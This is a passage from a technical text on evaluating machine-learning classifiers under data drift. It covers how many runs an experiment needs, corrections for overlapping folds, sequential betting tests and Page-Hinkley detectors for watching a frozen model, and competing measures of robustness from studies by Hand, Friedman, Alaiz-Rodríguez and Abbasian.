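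Confidence intervals can contain the same mistake. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, simulated the common practice of resampling the test examples while keeping the trained models fixed. When randomness in training was the main source of variation, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference between the methods only about 53% of the time. Adding more runs made the intervals narrower but no more likely to contain the true difference.

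Bifet and colleagues also checked whether the tests detect real differences, since a test that never found any would have no false positives. They made one classifier worse by corrupting 5% of its predictions. With cross-validation or the bootstrap, Wilcoxon's test detected the change in 79% to 84% of comparisons. With split-validation, where each fold trains on only a tenth of the data, the rate was 51% to 54%. Detection rates were much lower on the SEA streams, between 11% and 29%.

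### Folds that share their data

Both of the better tests still had false-positive rates above the nominal 5%. Bifet and colleagues think the likely reason is that the folds aren't independent. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight-ninths of their examples. If the shared examples happen to suit one of the forests, it will win in most folds, and a test that treats the folds as independent will overstate the significance of the difference.

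Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, worked out a correction for repeated random splits. Suppose there are J splits, each with n₁ training and n₂ test examples, and the differences between two classifiers have a sample variance s². The usual formula for the variance of the average difference is s²/J. The corrected one is

(1/J + n₂/n₁) × s²

For ten splits of 90% and 10%, the bracket is 0.10 + 0.11 = 0.21, so the standard error is 1.45 times what the usual formula gives. If the correction is accurate, an uncorrected t-test at the 5% level would give a significant difference between equal classifiers about 15% of the time. The second term doesn't shrink as the number of splits grows, for the same reason that more learner seeds can't make up for having a single stream. A hundred splits would only lower the bracket to 0.12.

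The correction relies on a rough guess at the correlation between splits. Nadeau and Bengio call this guess naive, but the correction worked well in their simulations. When they compared a decision tree with a nearest-neighbour classifier on 500 small samples of a letter-recognition data set, the uncorrected test rejected true null hypotheses far more often than its nominal 10%, while the corrected test's rate stayed close to 10%. Bengio and Grandvalet (2003) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no estimator of that variance is unbiased for every distribution.

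Shared training data can't explain all the excess errors in the forest experiment, though. Wilcoxon's test had its highest error rates, 14% and 19%, in split-validation, where the training sets don't overlap. Any two of those folds do share eight-ninths of their test examples. The sign test's excess errors probably have a simpler cause. In their worked example, Bifet and colleagues call a classifier significantly better if it wins eight of ten folds. But two equal classifiers produce a result at least that uneven 10.9% of the time, even with independent folds. If the experiment used the same cut-off, that alone would account for the observed 9% to 12%. Requiring nine wins out of ten would lower the rate to 2.1%.

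An experimenter with a generator can avoid sharing data between runs by giving each run its own stream of new training and test examples. The runs are then independent, and the ordinary statistical tests need no correction.

### Choosing the number of runs

Three runs are common in published work but usually too few. *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation* (2025) compared the differences between methods on three seeds with the average differences over 100. The method that was ahead often varied among the three seeds, and even when one method was ahead on all three, the other was sometimes ahead on average over 100. In *With the Right Representation, Classical Machine Learning Rivals Deep Models* (2026), two versions of a model for predicting the similarity of smells swapped places from seed to seed. Over five seeds, their average correlations with human judgements were 0.7877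 and 0.7879.

The number needed depends on the smallest gap that would matter, δ, and on the variance V of the paired differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of δ at the 5% level, the experimenter needs about

n = 7.85 × V/δ²

runs, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². These are the numbers for the two classifiers in the table of eight streams:

| True gap | Both on the same streams | Each on its own streams |
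|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 5 | 53 |
| 1 point | 18 | 212 |
| 0.5 points | 71 | 848 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed. Reveron-Fonseca used the same formula for the grid-world networks and got 11 pairs of runs for a gap of 10 points and 43 for a gap of 5.

Reveron-Fonseca also reduced every run to a yes-or-no verdict on whether the network had learned the task. Replaying the same trained networks changed the verdict for 8 of 30 runs, and detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in the success rate would have taken 93 pairs. After a change of concept, it is better to record the fall in accuracy than to count how many runs "held up", because counting is likely to be similarly wasteful if many runs end up near the cut-off.

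To show that two classifiers are equally robust, the experimenter must fix a margin in advance, as in the test of the protein model. Knopov and Shvai require the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely within that margin. If the classifiers are truly equal, about 8.56 × V/δ² runs give an 80% chance of passing, where δ is now the margin. For the classifiers in the table and a margin of 1 point, that is 20 streams.

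An earlier study by Knopov compared two ways of training an image model, with two runs of each. The average AUCs differed by less than 0.006, within the 0.01 margin for equivalence, but the test could not confirm that the methods were equivalent. With so few runs, it had only about a 3% chance of doing so even if the methods were identical. Confirming equivalence would have taken 12 runs of each.

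The variance is usually estimated from a pilot, and the estimate is poor if the pilot is small. With two runs per method, the 95% interval for the required number of runs was 4 to 3,542. Knopov and Shvai therefore suggest using an upper confidence bound on the pilot's variance instead of the estimate, and doing at least five runs per method even if the formula gives fewer. If the eight streams in the table were a pilot, an 80% upper bound would raise the requirement for a gap of 1 point from 18 streams to 33.

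The experimenter should fix the number of runs before the main runs begin and exclude the pilot runs from the final test. Adding runs until the difference becomes significant, or testing after every batch, raises the false positive rate. An experimenter worried about a rare collapse needs 59 runs to bound the 5% quantile, or 299 to bound the 1% quantile, however small the variance looks.

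## Judging whether performance has fallen while batches are still arriving

The significance tests in the previous section work when the evaluator collects all the results and then tests once. Someone who monitors a frozen model in use would rather test after every batch and replace the model as soon as its error rate has risen. Ordinary tests give far too many false alarms when repeated after every batch.

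### The cost of looking repeatedly

Suppose the classifier's performance doesn't change, and the evaluator tests each of twenty batches separately at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Pooling all the data so far into each new test reduces false alarms, because successive tests then share most of their data and tend to agree. Even so, twenty tests produce at least one false alarm about 25% of the time, and a false alarm is practically certain if testing never stops. In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated how this probability grows with the number of tests, including exact results for yes-or-no outcomes such as a classifier's errors.

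A stricter significance level corrects for repeated looks if their number is fixed in advance. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that ten looks raise a 5% false alarm rate to nearly 20%, and that testing at 1.07% each time brings it back to 5%. If the stream has no last batch, the evaluator could instead give look number i a share of the 5% proportional to 1/i², so that the total never exceeds 5%. The twentieth look would then be tested at 0.0076%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this correction and found it much more conservative than a method based on betting.

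### A test that allows any number of looks

In the betting test, the evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each prediction being wrong. After each prediction, the evaluator multiplies the stake by

1 + λ(e − ε)

where e is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, ε is the highest acceptable error rate, and λ is the size of the bet. The alarm goes off when the stake reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false alarm rate of 5%.

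With ε = 0.10 and λ = 1, an error multiplies the stake by 1.9 and a correct prediction multiplies it by 0.9. If the true error rate is p, the expected factor is 1.9p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 + p. This is 1 at an error rate of 10% and less than 1 below it, so the bets are fair or unfavourable while the model is acceptable. Under these conditions, the probability that a stake of 1 ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. Otherwise a player who stopped on reaching 20 would come out ahead on average. This bound, known as Ville's inequality, holds over an unlimited sequence of predictions, so the evaluator can check the stake after each one.

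If the error rate is 30%, the logarithm of the stake grows by an average of 0.3 × ln 1.9 + 0.7 × ln 0.9 = 0.119 per prediction. The stake therefore takes about ln 20/0.119 = 25 predictions to reach 20. Eight errors among the first 25 predictions would bring it to 1.9⁸ × 0.9¹⁷ = 28, while seven would bring it to 13.

The size of the bet doesn't affect the false alarm guarantee, but it determines which changes the test can detect:

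| True error rate | Predictions until the alarm, λ = 0.2 | Predictions until the alarm, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | about 1,440 | usually never |
| 16% | about 315 | about 210 |
| 20% | about 175 | about 70 |
| 30% | about 85 | about 25 |

With λ = 1, the stake tends to shrink at any error rate below 14.1%, even though rates above 10% exceed the model's limit. An evaluator who sees no alarm could wrongly conclude that the model is still within that limit.

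Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, avoid guessing the right bet by recalculating λ before each prediction. They set λ to (μ − ε)/(σ² + (μ − ε)²), where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the earlier errors, and keep it between 0 and 1/(2ε). If 30% of earlier predictions were wrong and ε = 0.1, then λ = 0.2/(0.21 + 0.04) = 0.8.

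### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee has four conditions:

- The loss for each prediction has a known range, such as 0 to 1.
- λ lies between 0 and 1/ε and depends only on earlier results.
- The evaluator scores every prediction, or a sample chosen without regard to whether the model was right.
- While the model is acceptable, the chance that the next prediction is wrong never exceeds ε, whatever has happened so far.

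Late labels only postpone the alarm, as long as the evaluator processes the predictions in an order that doesn't depend on the outcomes.

The fourth condition is stricter than an average error rate of at most ε, though it allows predictions to be dependent. Suppose spam arrives in campaigns of ten near-copies, and a filter gets one campaign in ten entirely wrong and the others entirely right. Its average error rate is 10%, but after the first mistake in a campaign, the next copy is certain to be wrong, and ten errors in a row multiply the stake by 1.9¹⁰ = 613. The stake passes 20 if any of the first four campaigns is a bad one. This happens 34% of the time, so the false alarm rate is at least that high instead of 5%. Placing one bet per campaign, with e as the share of its messages that the filter got wrong, restores the guarantee if campaigns are independent, but the test then takes about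 ten times as many messages to detect a change.

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, show how unreliable a monitor can be when its assumption fails. Their monitor is a related betting test that assumes the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. They used it with frozen forecasting models and a small filter that corrected the models' output, learning from each result. An alarm made the filter adapt faster. If the scores had been exchangeable, the monitor with α = 5% would have raised an alarm in at most about 7 of the 135 runs on real data, but it raised one in all 135.

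Real data may contain real changes, so those alarms weren't necessarily false. But in another test, Han and Qu ran the whole system on simulated streams without drift, and it raised alarms in all 60 runs. On independent scores that didn't come from the filter, the same monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. The system's own learning had therefore broken the assumption. In one case, the alarms also raised the final average squared error from 0.36 to about 3, mainly because each alarm partly reset the filter.

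Han and Qu recommend testing any such monitor on data without drift, which a stream generator can easily produce. The experimenter can run the monitor on 200 streams that never change but have realistic dependence between examples. At α = 5%, the monitor should raise false alarms on about 10 streams or fewer, and more than 16 would suggest that an assumption is wrong.

### Setting the limit from a measured score

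The betting test needs a value for ε, but the evaluator usually wants to know whether the error rate has risen since training, and the starting error rate is itself an estimate. Podkopaev and Ramdas handle this in three steps:

1. Calculate an upper confidence bound U on the starting error rate from the held-back examples.
2. Choose a tolerance, the rise in error that is too small to matter.
3. After each prediction or batch, calculate a lower bound on the later error rate that stays valid however often one looks. Raise the alarm when it exceeds U plus the tolerance.

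They divide the 5% false alarm rate equally between the two bounds. Using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of numbers between 0 and 1, U is √(ln(1/0.025)/(2n)) above the measured error rate for n held-back examples. For a SEA stream that switches from function 1 to function 3, a perfect frozen classifier's error rises from 10% to 16%. With a tolerance of 2 points, the number of held-back examples decides whether the test can ever detect this:

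| Held-back examples | Margin for the starting score | Alarm threshold | Can it detect 16%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 16.3% | no |
| 20,000 | 1.0 point | 13.0% | yes |

Bounds that account for the variance are tighter. Podkopaev and Ramdas needed a margin of only about 2.5 points with 1,000 examples in their own simulation.

The tolerance separates harmful changes from harmless ones. Of several distortions applied to handwritten digits, only shifts consistently raised a network's error by more than the 10-point tolerance, although they looked like the mildest distortion to a person. A test for any change in the images would also raise alarms for the harmless distortions.

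*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to need fewer true labels by having a second model label the rest. Suppose a batch has 50 emails with true labels and 950 without. According to the second model's labels, the filter is wrong on 8% of the 950 and 10% of the 50. According to the true labels, it is wrong on 14% of the 50. The estimated error rate is 8% + (14% − 10%) = 12%. This estimate is unbiased however bad the second model is, provided that the 50 are a random sample and not, for example, emails that users complained about.

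*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses similar bounds for models that adjust to incoming data. One version needs no later labels but makes assumptions about the model's uncertainty scores. Two other studies monitor predicted probabilities instead of errors. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses a betting-based test of whether a model's calibration has stayed the same. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) tests whether the odds of default still rise as steeply with a credit model's predictions as they did before. A general increase in defaults doesn't affect the result.

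### Changes that come late

The betting test is slow to react when a model has worked well for a long time. After 1,000 predictions at an error rate of exactly 10%, the stake with λ = 1 has typically shrunk to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. If the error rate then rises to 30%, the stake first has to recover, so the alarm takes about 280 predictions instead of 25. Podkopaev and Ramdas's bound has a similar problem because it applies to the average error since monitoring began. After the same 1,000 predictions, it takes another 333 at a 30% error rate for that average to pass 15%.

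The evaluator can fix this by starting a new bet at every prediction and raising the alarm when any bet reaches the threshold. With a fixed λ, the evaluator only has to track one number, resetting it to 1 whenever it falls below 1. With so many bets running, a false alarm will eventually occur, so the threshold now guarantees only a minimum average time until the first one. A threshold of 20 guarantees an average of only 20 predictions. A threshold of 10,000 guarantees 10,000, and the alarm still sounds about 78 predictions after the error rate rises to 30%, whenever that happens.

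In a simulation, the experimenter knows the change point and could start the test there. This would make detection look faster than it can be in practice, where nobody knows the change point in advance.

### The Page-Hinkley test

The Page-Hinkley test, an older method that is common in research on data streams, adds up evidence instead of multiplying it. For each new value x, usually 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the evaluator updates a sum

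m(t) = m(t−1) + x(t) − x̄(t) − δ

where x̄(t) is the average of all values so far and δ is a tolerance. The alarm goes off when m rises more than a threshold h above its lowest value so far.

With δ = 0.05 and h = 50, the sum falls by 0.05 per example on average while the error rate stays at 10%. If the rate jumps to 30% after a long quiet period, the sum rises by about 0.15 per example, and the alarm goes off after about 333 examples. But if the jump comes within the first 390 examples or so, the alarm usually never goes off, because the average x̄ gets too close to the new error rate before the sum has risen by h. If the model is frozen, the evaluator can avoid this by replacing x̄ with the starting score from held-back data.

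Unlike the betting test, Page-Hinkley has no built-in false alarm rate. The evaluator has to choose h by trial, preferably on simulated streams without drift.

Gama and colleagues tested what happens when x is an average of past errors. They used four kinds of simulated stream, each with one abrupt change, and two versions of a Hoeffding tree that kept learning. They ran every combination ten times, with δ = 0.1 and h = 100.

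| Average fed to the test | Stream and learner pairs with any detection | Delay on the waveform stream, better learner |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 1 of 8 | 19,698 examples |
| Window of 1,000 | 8 of 8 | 1,069 examples |
| Window of 5,000 | 8 of 8 | 3,133 examples |
| Fading factor 0.997 | 8 of 8 | 836 examples |

Across all ten window lengths and fading factors, the test missed the change in 7 of 800 runs and raised no false alarms. Error averaged over the whole history failed to reveal the change because at least 32,000 examples came before it, and an average over that many examples rises very slowly afterwards.

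They also tried feeding the test the ratio of a short-term average to a long-term one. This cut the delays to hundreds of examples but was less reliable. With windows of 1,000 and 5,000, the test raised 15 false alarms in 80 runs.

These results apply to large changes. With δ = 0.1, the test would ignore the 6-point rise in the SEA example completely.

### Alarms depend on the classifier

Most drift detectors use only a classifier's errors as input, so their performance depends on the classifier. Iovine and colleagues compared three detectors, CUSUM, ADWIN and DDM, on one simulated stream with gradual changes. CUSUM is closely related to Page-Hinkley. ADWIN compares the older and newer parts of a window of recent errors, and DDM checks whether the error rate has risen above its lowest value so far. Each detector's score is the average time between false alarms divided by the average detection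 delay, multiplied by the share of changes detected.

| Classifier | ADWIN | CUSUM | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 10.4 | 14.2 | **29.6** |
| Hoeffding tree | 8.8 | **40.4** | 1.1 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 7.2 | **22.9** | 14.4 |

DDM was the best detector with naive Bayes but by far the worst with the Hoeffding tree, where it gave a false alarm about every 1,400 examples instead of every 238,000. Testing three detectors on one stream isn't enough to tell how often such reversals happen. Iovine and colleagues therefore used a single simple type of classifier in the main benchmark, with ten detectors and 16 data sets. No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN found the most changes but gave many false alarms, while Page-Hinkley gave few but was slow. All detectors ran with default settings, which may have put some at a disadvantage.

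A detector's score also depends on the scoring rules. The benchmark counts an alarm as correct only if it comes within a fixed number of examples after a change, and ignores repeated alarms within that period. A detector that reacts 2,000 examples after a change gets a correct detection if the limit is 5,000, but both a miss and a false alarm if the limit is 1,000.

Some studies avoid these rules by retraining a classifier at every alarm and ranking detectors by the classifier's accuracy. Komorniczak tested this with random alarms and found that higher accuracy went with fewer missed changes but also with more false alarms. The link between accuracy and detection quality was weakest on SEA, Sine and AGRAWAL streams. For Sine and AGRAWAL, this may be because the restarts with a new seed described earlier don't change the labelling rule.

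### A frozen model as a measuring instrument

A classifier that adapts quickly can hide a change from the monitor. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, studied this with an adaptive random forest, which replaces trees that go out of date. They simulated financial data with 1,080 changes and counted how many each monitor detected:

| Classifier | Page-Hinkley | ADWIN |
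|---|---|---|
| Adaptive forest | 0 | 1,063 |
| Forest that never replaces trees | 913 | 959 |
| Single Hoeffding tree | 932 | – |

Page-Hinkley detects a change only after errors have continued long enough for evidence to build up, and the adaptive forest recovered before that happened. An evaluator who used only Page-Hinkley would therefore have concluded that the stream never changed. ADWIN compares recent averages and can react to a short burst of errors, so it did best with the adaptive forest.

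Larger changes can even be harder to detect. In another simulation, a CUSUM monitor with a threshold of 25 missed 8% of changes that raised the error rate by 33 points, but 96% of those that raised it by 50 points, because the forest adapted faster to the larger change. With a frozen classifier, the same monitor would detect a 50-point rise after about 50 examples. Earlier studies may have overlooked the problem because SEA's standard sequence of changes raises the error rate by at most 21 points.

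The trees in the forest that never replaces them keep learning, so it is not a frozen model. Minato and colleagues used a fully frozen copy only to find what had reduced the errors. Learning within the existing trees accounted for 98.6% of the reduction, and the first replacement of a tree for 0.7%. Blocking only the replacements raised the detection rate from 0 to 49 out of 100 in one setting, so a monitor that adds up errors works best if learning stops altogether.

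A model that doesn't learn is less accurate after a change. After the largest simulated change, the forest that never replaced trees scored about 74.5%, compared with 98.5% for the adaptive one. But a team can use the updating model for decisions and a frozen copy only for monitoring. The frozen copy's error rate can change only by chance or because the stream has changed, so the betting test can use a fixed limit.

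An alarm from the frozen copy doesn't mean that the updating model is performing badly. A retrained reference is needed to tell whether the concept changed or the data became harder. If the concept changes again after an alarm, the old copy's error rate may stay about the same or even fall, so the team should freeze a new copy and measure a new starting score once it has enough labelled examples of the new concept.

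## How the choice of test changes the verdict on robustness

To say which of two classifiers withstands change better, an evaluator has to choose a measure of robustness. Researchers use at least four, and these can rank the same two classifiers differently. This choice doesn't arise for an alarm, which only has to detect a rise in one model's error rate.

### Four measures of robustness

Suppose classifier A scores 95% in the training period and 85% on later batches, while classifier B scores 80% and then 78%. The evaluator also retrains a copy of each as a reference. On the later batches, the retrained A scores 86% and the retrained B scores 80%.

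| Measure | A | B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later accuracy | 85% | 78% | A |
| Fall in accuracy (starting minus later) | 10 points | 2 points | B |
| Share retained (later divided by starting) | 89% | 97.5% | B |
| Gap to the retrained reference | 1 point | 2 points | A |

Later accuracy matters most to a team that must freeze one of the two classifiers and use it for the period tested. The fall in accuracy matters more if the classifier will stay in use longer. If each classifier kept losing accuracy at the rate seen in the test, A would score 75% and B 76% after twice as long. But a small fall doesn't by itself make a classifier good, since one that tosses a coin never loses accuracy.

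The share retained is convenient for comparing tasks of different difficulty, but it depends on whether the evaluator counts successes or errors. A keeps 89% of its accuracy, yet its error rate triples from 5% to 15%. The measure also includes accuracy achievable by guessing. With two equally common classes, guessing scores 50%, so A keeps 35 of its 45 percentage points above guessing (78%) and B keeps 28 of its 30 (93%).

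The gap measures how much accuracy retraining would gain. If a retrained A reached 94% instead of 86%, its gap would be 9 points and B would be ahead. Each classifier needs a retrained classifier of the same kind as its reference, because subtracting both later scores from one common reference always gives the same ranking as later accuracy.

### A tree and a linear rule on bank loans

These differences matter in a long-running dispute about whether simple classifiers withstand change better than complex ones. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argued that they often do. Simple models capture the largest differences between the classes, so a complex model's extra accuracy has to come from finer details. Hand expects those details to change first, in which case the complex model would lose its advantage.

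Hand's main evidence comes from 92,258 customers who took out two-year personal loans from a large British bank between 1993 and 1997. The bank recorded 17 attributes for each customer, and 8.9% turned out to be bad customers. Hand compared linear discriminant analysis, which compares a fixed weighted sum of the attributes with a threshold, and a decision tree, which splits customers on one attribute at a time.

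Both classifiers learned from customers 1, 3, 5, ..., 4,999, in the order the bank accepted them. Hand then tested them, without further training, on customers 2, 4, 6, ..., 60,000. The even-numbered customers among the first 5,000 provide a starting score from the training period. Errors on bad customers count about ten times as much as errors on good ones, which gives the two classes equal weight overall. With a plain error rate, a rule that accepted everybody would have been wrong only 8.9% of the time.

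The tree had the lower cost at first. Its lead began to fade after a while, but this became clear only at around the 40,000th customer. Hand estimates that the bank would also have had to wait until about the 40,000th customer to know the outcomes for its first 5,000, because nobody knows whether a two-year loan is good until the two years are over. This is consistent with the bank's average intake of about 1,560 customers a month, or some 37,500 in two years.

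So the tree's lead faded at about the time the bank could first have benefited from it. An average over the whole test would not show this. If the tree had led by 3 points up to customer 40,000 and had no lead afterwards, its average lead over all 60,000 customers would be 2 points, although no bank could have benefited from it.

Hand waits for the full term before labelling any customers. The bank could have labelled defaulters earlier, since a default is final, but the training set would then contain the early defaulters and none of the good customers from the same months.

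The tree's performance fell more than the linear rule's, but Hand does not report that the linear rule overtook it. Later accuracy therefore shows only that the simple classifier was about as good. Hand used just one training window, which contained roughly 220 bad customers if the overall rate applied, and a different window might have changed the result, as it did for the malware detectors with temporal luck. Hand also did not retrain the tree on later customers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the old tree had gone out of date or the later customers offered less fine detail to exploit.

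### Friedman's reply

Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, agrees that drift is important and that researchers neglect it, but does not agree that older and simpler methods cope with it better. Most modern methods have a regularisation setting, which limits how closely the model can follow its training data. The model predicts the same thing for everyone at the highest setting and can fit every detail at the lowest, so users can make a modern method as simple as they like. If the user doesn't know how the population will drift, Friedman sees no reason to expect one heavily regularised method to beat another.

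Friedman warns that cross-validation, the usual way to choose how much to regularise, assumes that future data will resemble the training data. If the data drift, it lets the model fit too much detail, so the user should regularise more than cross-validation suggests. Older methods do not always regularise enough either. Linear discriminant analysis, for example, fails completely when there are many more attributes than training examples, as is common in genetics.

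In *Rejoinder*, Hand (2006) accepted the advice to use extra regularisation but pointed out that it doesn't specify how much. Unless the right amount is known, a heavily regularised modern method has no clear advantage over an old one that is simple by design. Tuning on the last months of the training window, as Pendlebury and colleagues did, is a partial solution that works to the extent that drift within the window resembles later drift.

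The two also read the same error rates differently. Hand had compared linear discriminant analysis with the best published result on ten data sets. On one of them, which involves classifying segments of images, the error rates were:

| Method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Always guess the largest class | 76% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 8.3% |
| Best published method | 1.4% |

Hand emphasised that the linear method achieves 91% of the possible improvement over guessing, while Friedman emphasised that it makes nearly six times as many errors as the best method. Friedman gave the example of a post office whose machine misreads zip codes, where twice as many errors cost twice as much to correct. Hand agreed that the ratio of error rates suits that case, because handwriting changes little, but would not rely on it where populations change quickly. If drift added 5 points of error to both methods,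 their error rates would rise from 8.3% and 1.4% to 13.3% and 6.4%. The ratio would fall from nearly six to about two, although the difference would still be 6.9 points.

Hand also conceded that no single example could settle the matter. If a simple classifier did better on one drifting data set, a critic could always build a more elaborate model suited to that drift. Hand's claim is about users who don't know how their data will change, so it has to be tested on many different changes.

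### Simulated changes

Alaiz-Rodríguez and Japkowicz (2008), in *Assessing the Impact of Changing Environments on Classifier Performance*, tested whether simple classifiers are more robust to change than complex ones, using artificial but realistic data in which they controlled the change. When the population drifted mildly, simple classifiers lost more performance than complex ones. When it drifted severely, or when the definition of the classes changed, all the classifiers lost about the same amount. The complex classifiers remained more accurate in every case.

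The last result partly reflects how well the classifiers performed before the drift. If the performance of two classifiers drops by the same amount, the one that was ahead stays ahead. The results for severe drift therefore count against Hand's claim, but only the results for mild drift show that complex classifiers withstand change better.

Alaiz-Rodríguez and Japkowicz also found that a change can make the task easier or harder, which makes the raw fall hard to interpret. They proposed a metric that takes this into account. The problem is easy to see with invented numbers for a classifier that scores 90% before the change:

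| Later data | Frozen model | Retrained reference | Fall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 90% | 97% | 0 points | 7 points |
| Harder | 82% | 83% | 8 points | 1 point |

The model has gone out of date only on the easier data, where retraining would remove most of its errors. Yet judging robustness by the fall in accuracy would rate the model as perfect on the easier data and poor on the harder data.

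### Corrupted attributes

Abbasian, Drummond and colleagues (2010), in *Robustness of Classifiers to Changing Environments*, produced change by corrupting attributes in the test data. They trained eight kinds of classifier on clean data from six well-known data sets and, for each data set, found the five attributes most informative about the class. They then took one of these attributes at a time and replaced its value with a random one in 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the test rows.

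They left one data set, on breast cancer, out of the ranking because the classifiers hardly did better on it than guessing, so there was little accuracy to lose. On the other five, the average falls in accuracy were:

| Classifier | Average fall |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 5.2 points |
| Neural network | 8.8 points |
| AdaBoost | 11.1 points |
| Random forest | 12.6 points |
| Bagging | 14.1 points |
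| Naive Bayes | 14.2 points |
| Logistic regression | 16.4 points |
| Single decision tree | 19.1 points |

AdaBoost, random forest and bagging all combine many trees. AdaBoost owes its third place to one data set, in which the classifier must recognise the 26 letters of the alphabet. The study's version of AdaBoost used trees that split the data only once, and it classified just 6.9% of the uncorrupted letters correctly. Corruption lowered this by only 0.2 points. Without the letters data set, AdaBoost's average fall would be 13.9 points, slightly worse than random forest's 13.6. Abbasian and colleagues noticed the problem and concluded that a robust classifier should have good initial accuracy as well as a small fall.

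The neural network benefits in the same way, though less obviously. These are the results for the letters, averaged over the five attributes and all levels of corruption:

| Classifier | Clean data | Corrupted data | Fall | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 80.5% | 71.7% | 8.7 | 89% |
| Nearest neighbour | 75.3% | 66.2% | 9.2 | 88% |
| Bagging | 76.4% | 64.7% | 11.7 | 85% |
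| Logistic regression | 74.8% | 59.5% | 15.3 | 80% |
| Single decision tree | 70.9% | 56.8% | 14.1 | 80% |
| Naive Bayes | 62.0% | 52.3% | 9.7 | 84% |
| Neural network | 29.5% | 24.8% | 4.7 | 84% |
| AdaBoost | 6.9% | 6.7% | 0.2 | 98% |

Excluding AdaBoost, the study names the neural network as the most robust classifier on this data set because its accuracy fell the least. But even the single tree, whose accuracy fell three times as much, was right more than twice as often as the neural network on the corrupted letters. Random forest had the highest accuracy on those letters, and the neural network had the second lowest.

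On other data sets the difference in robustness is real by any of these measures. In one of them, the task is to predict the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. The tree's score fell from 96% on clean data to 68% when its most informative attribute was corrupted, while nearest neighbour's fell from 92% to 90%. The other attributes evidently still held most of the information. The tree did badly because it relied on a single attribute, and retraining it without that attribute would probably have recovered much of the loss.

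The test was also unusually hard on trees. Abbasian and colleagues used their tree's formula for choosing splits to decide which attributes to corrupt, so they tended to corrupt the ones the tree relied on most. They raise this concern and suggest repeating the experiment with other ways of choosing the attributes.

### Why the three studies disagree

The type of change explains much of the disagreement. Suppose one attribute matches the label 90% of the time, and three weaker ones each match it 80% of the time, independently of one another. A classifier called "Single" copies the strong attribute and scores 90%. Another, "Majority", goes with the majority of the three weaker ones and scores 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%.

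| Change | Single | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 89.6% |
| The strong attribute becomes random | 50% | 89.6% |
| Each weak attribute matches only 70% of the time | 90% | 78.4% |

An experimenter who always corrupts the most informative attribute, as Abbasian and colleagues did, will find that classifiers like Majority are robust, but one who slightly weakens many attributes will find that they are not. Neither experiment shows which change is more common in practice.

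"Simple" also means something different in each study. Hand contrasted a linear rule with a tree. The nearest equivalents in the corruption experiment are logistic regression and the single tree, which were the two worst of the eight classifiers and differed by less than 3 points. Abbasian and colleagues expected classifiers that use many attributes to be more robust. Nearest neighbour and the neural network fit this, but naive Bayes and logistic regression also use every attribute and did badly, and the researchers could not explain why.

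Timing matters in the loan experiment because the labels arrive late. The corruption experiment has no time axis, since the researchers corrupted the test data all at once and measured only the loss of accuracy. A longer test can also change the result. In the TESSERACT malware experiments, the deep network led after two years but not after four.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Hand found that the complex classifier lost more accuracy than the simple one, while Alaiz-Rodríguez and Japkowicz found that it lost the same amount or less. Their findings on later accuracy are much closer. One study found that the complex classifier's lead shrank and the other that it persisted, but neither reported that the simple classifier ended up clearly ahead. Both studies therefore give a team choosing a classifier to freeze little reason to prefer the simple one on accuracy alone,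 though a small lead may not be worth the extra effort of a complex model.

### The same question for neural networks

*Drift Happens*, the July 2026 study of yearbook portraits, revives the question for neural networks. It concludes that the networks that fit their training period best also lose accuracy fastest. The evidence for this is the average fall, which the study calls decay. Averaged over all training years, a small network with no built-in knowledge of images (MLP-S) and a large convolutional network (CNN-L) compare as follows:

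| | MLP-S | CNN-L |
|---|---|---|
| Starting accuracy | 69.4% | 92.7% |
| Later accuracy | 62.3% | 79.0% |
| Fall | 7.1 points | 13.7 points |
| Share retained | 90% | 85% |
| Share retained of the accuracy above guessing | 63% | 68% |

Accuracy falls least for MLP-S out of all 21 models, but CNN-L is far more accurate on later portraits. MLP-S also retains a larger share of its accuracy than CNN-L, but a smaller share if the 50% expected from guessing is first subtracted from each score. The eight models whose accuracy falls most on the portraits are also the eight most accurate on later portraits.

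*Drift Happens* advises choosing a model based on both its starting accuracy and how long it will run before retraining. This advice is sound for very long periods, because the models' accuracy curves eventually cross and all approach 50%. But a team that chose the model with the smallest average fall in accuracy on the portraits would have got one of the less accurate models on later portraits.

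The average fall also has a flaw in its definition. The starting score averages one result per training date. The later score averages every pair of a training date and a later test date, so early models, which have more later dates to be tested on, count for more. Take three models trained through periods 1, 2 and 3 that score 60%, 80% and 90% on every period, so that none of them loses anything:

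- The starting score is (60 + 80 + 90)/3 = 76.7%.
- The later score is (60 + 60 + 80)/3 = 66.7%, because the first model counts twice and the last not at all.
- The "fall" is therefore 10 points.

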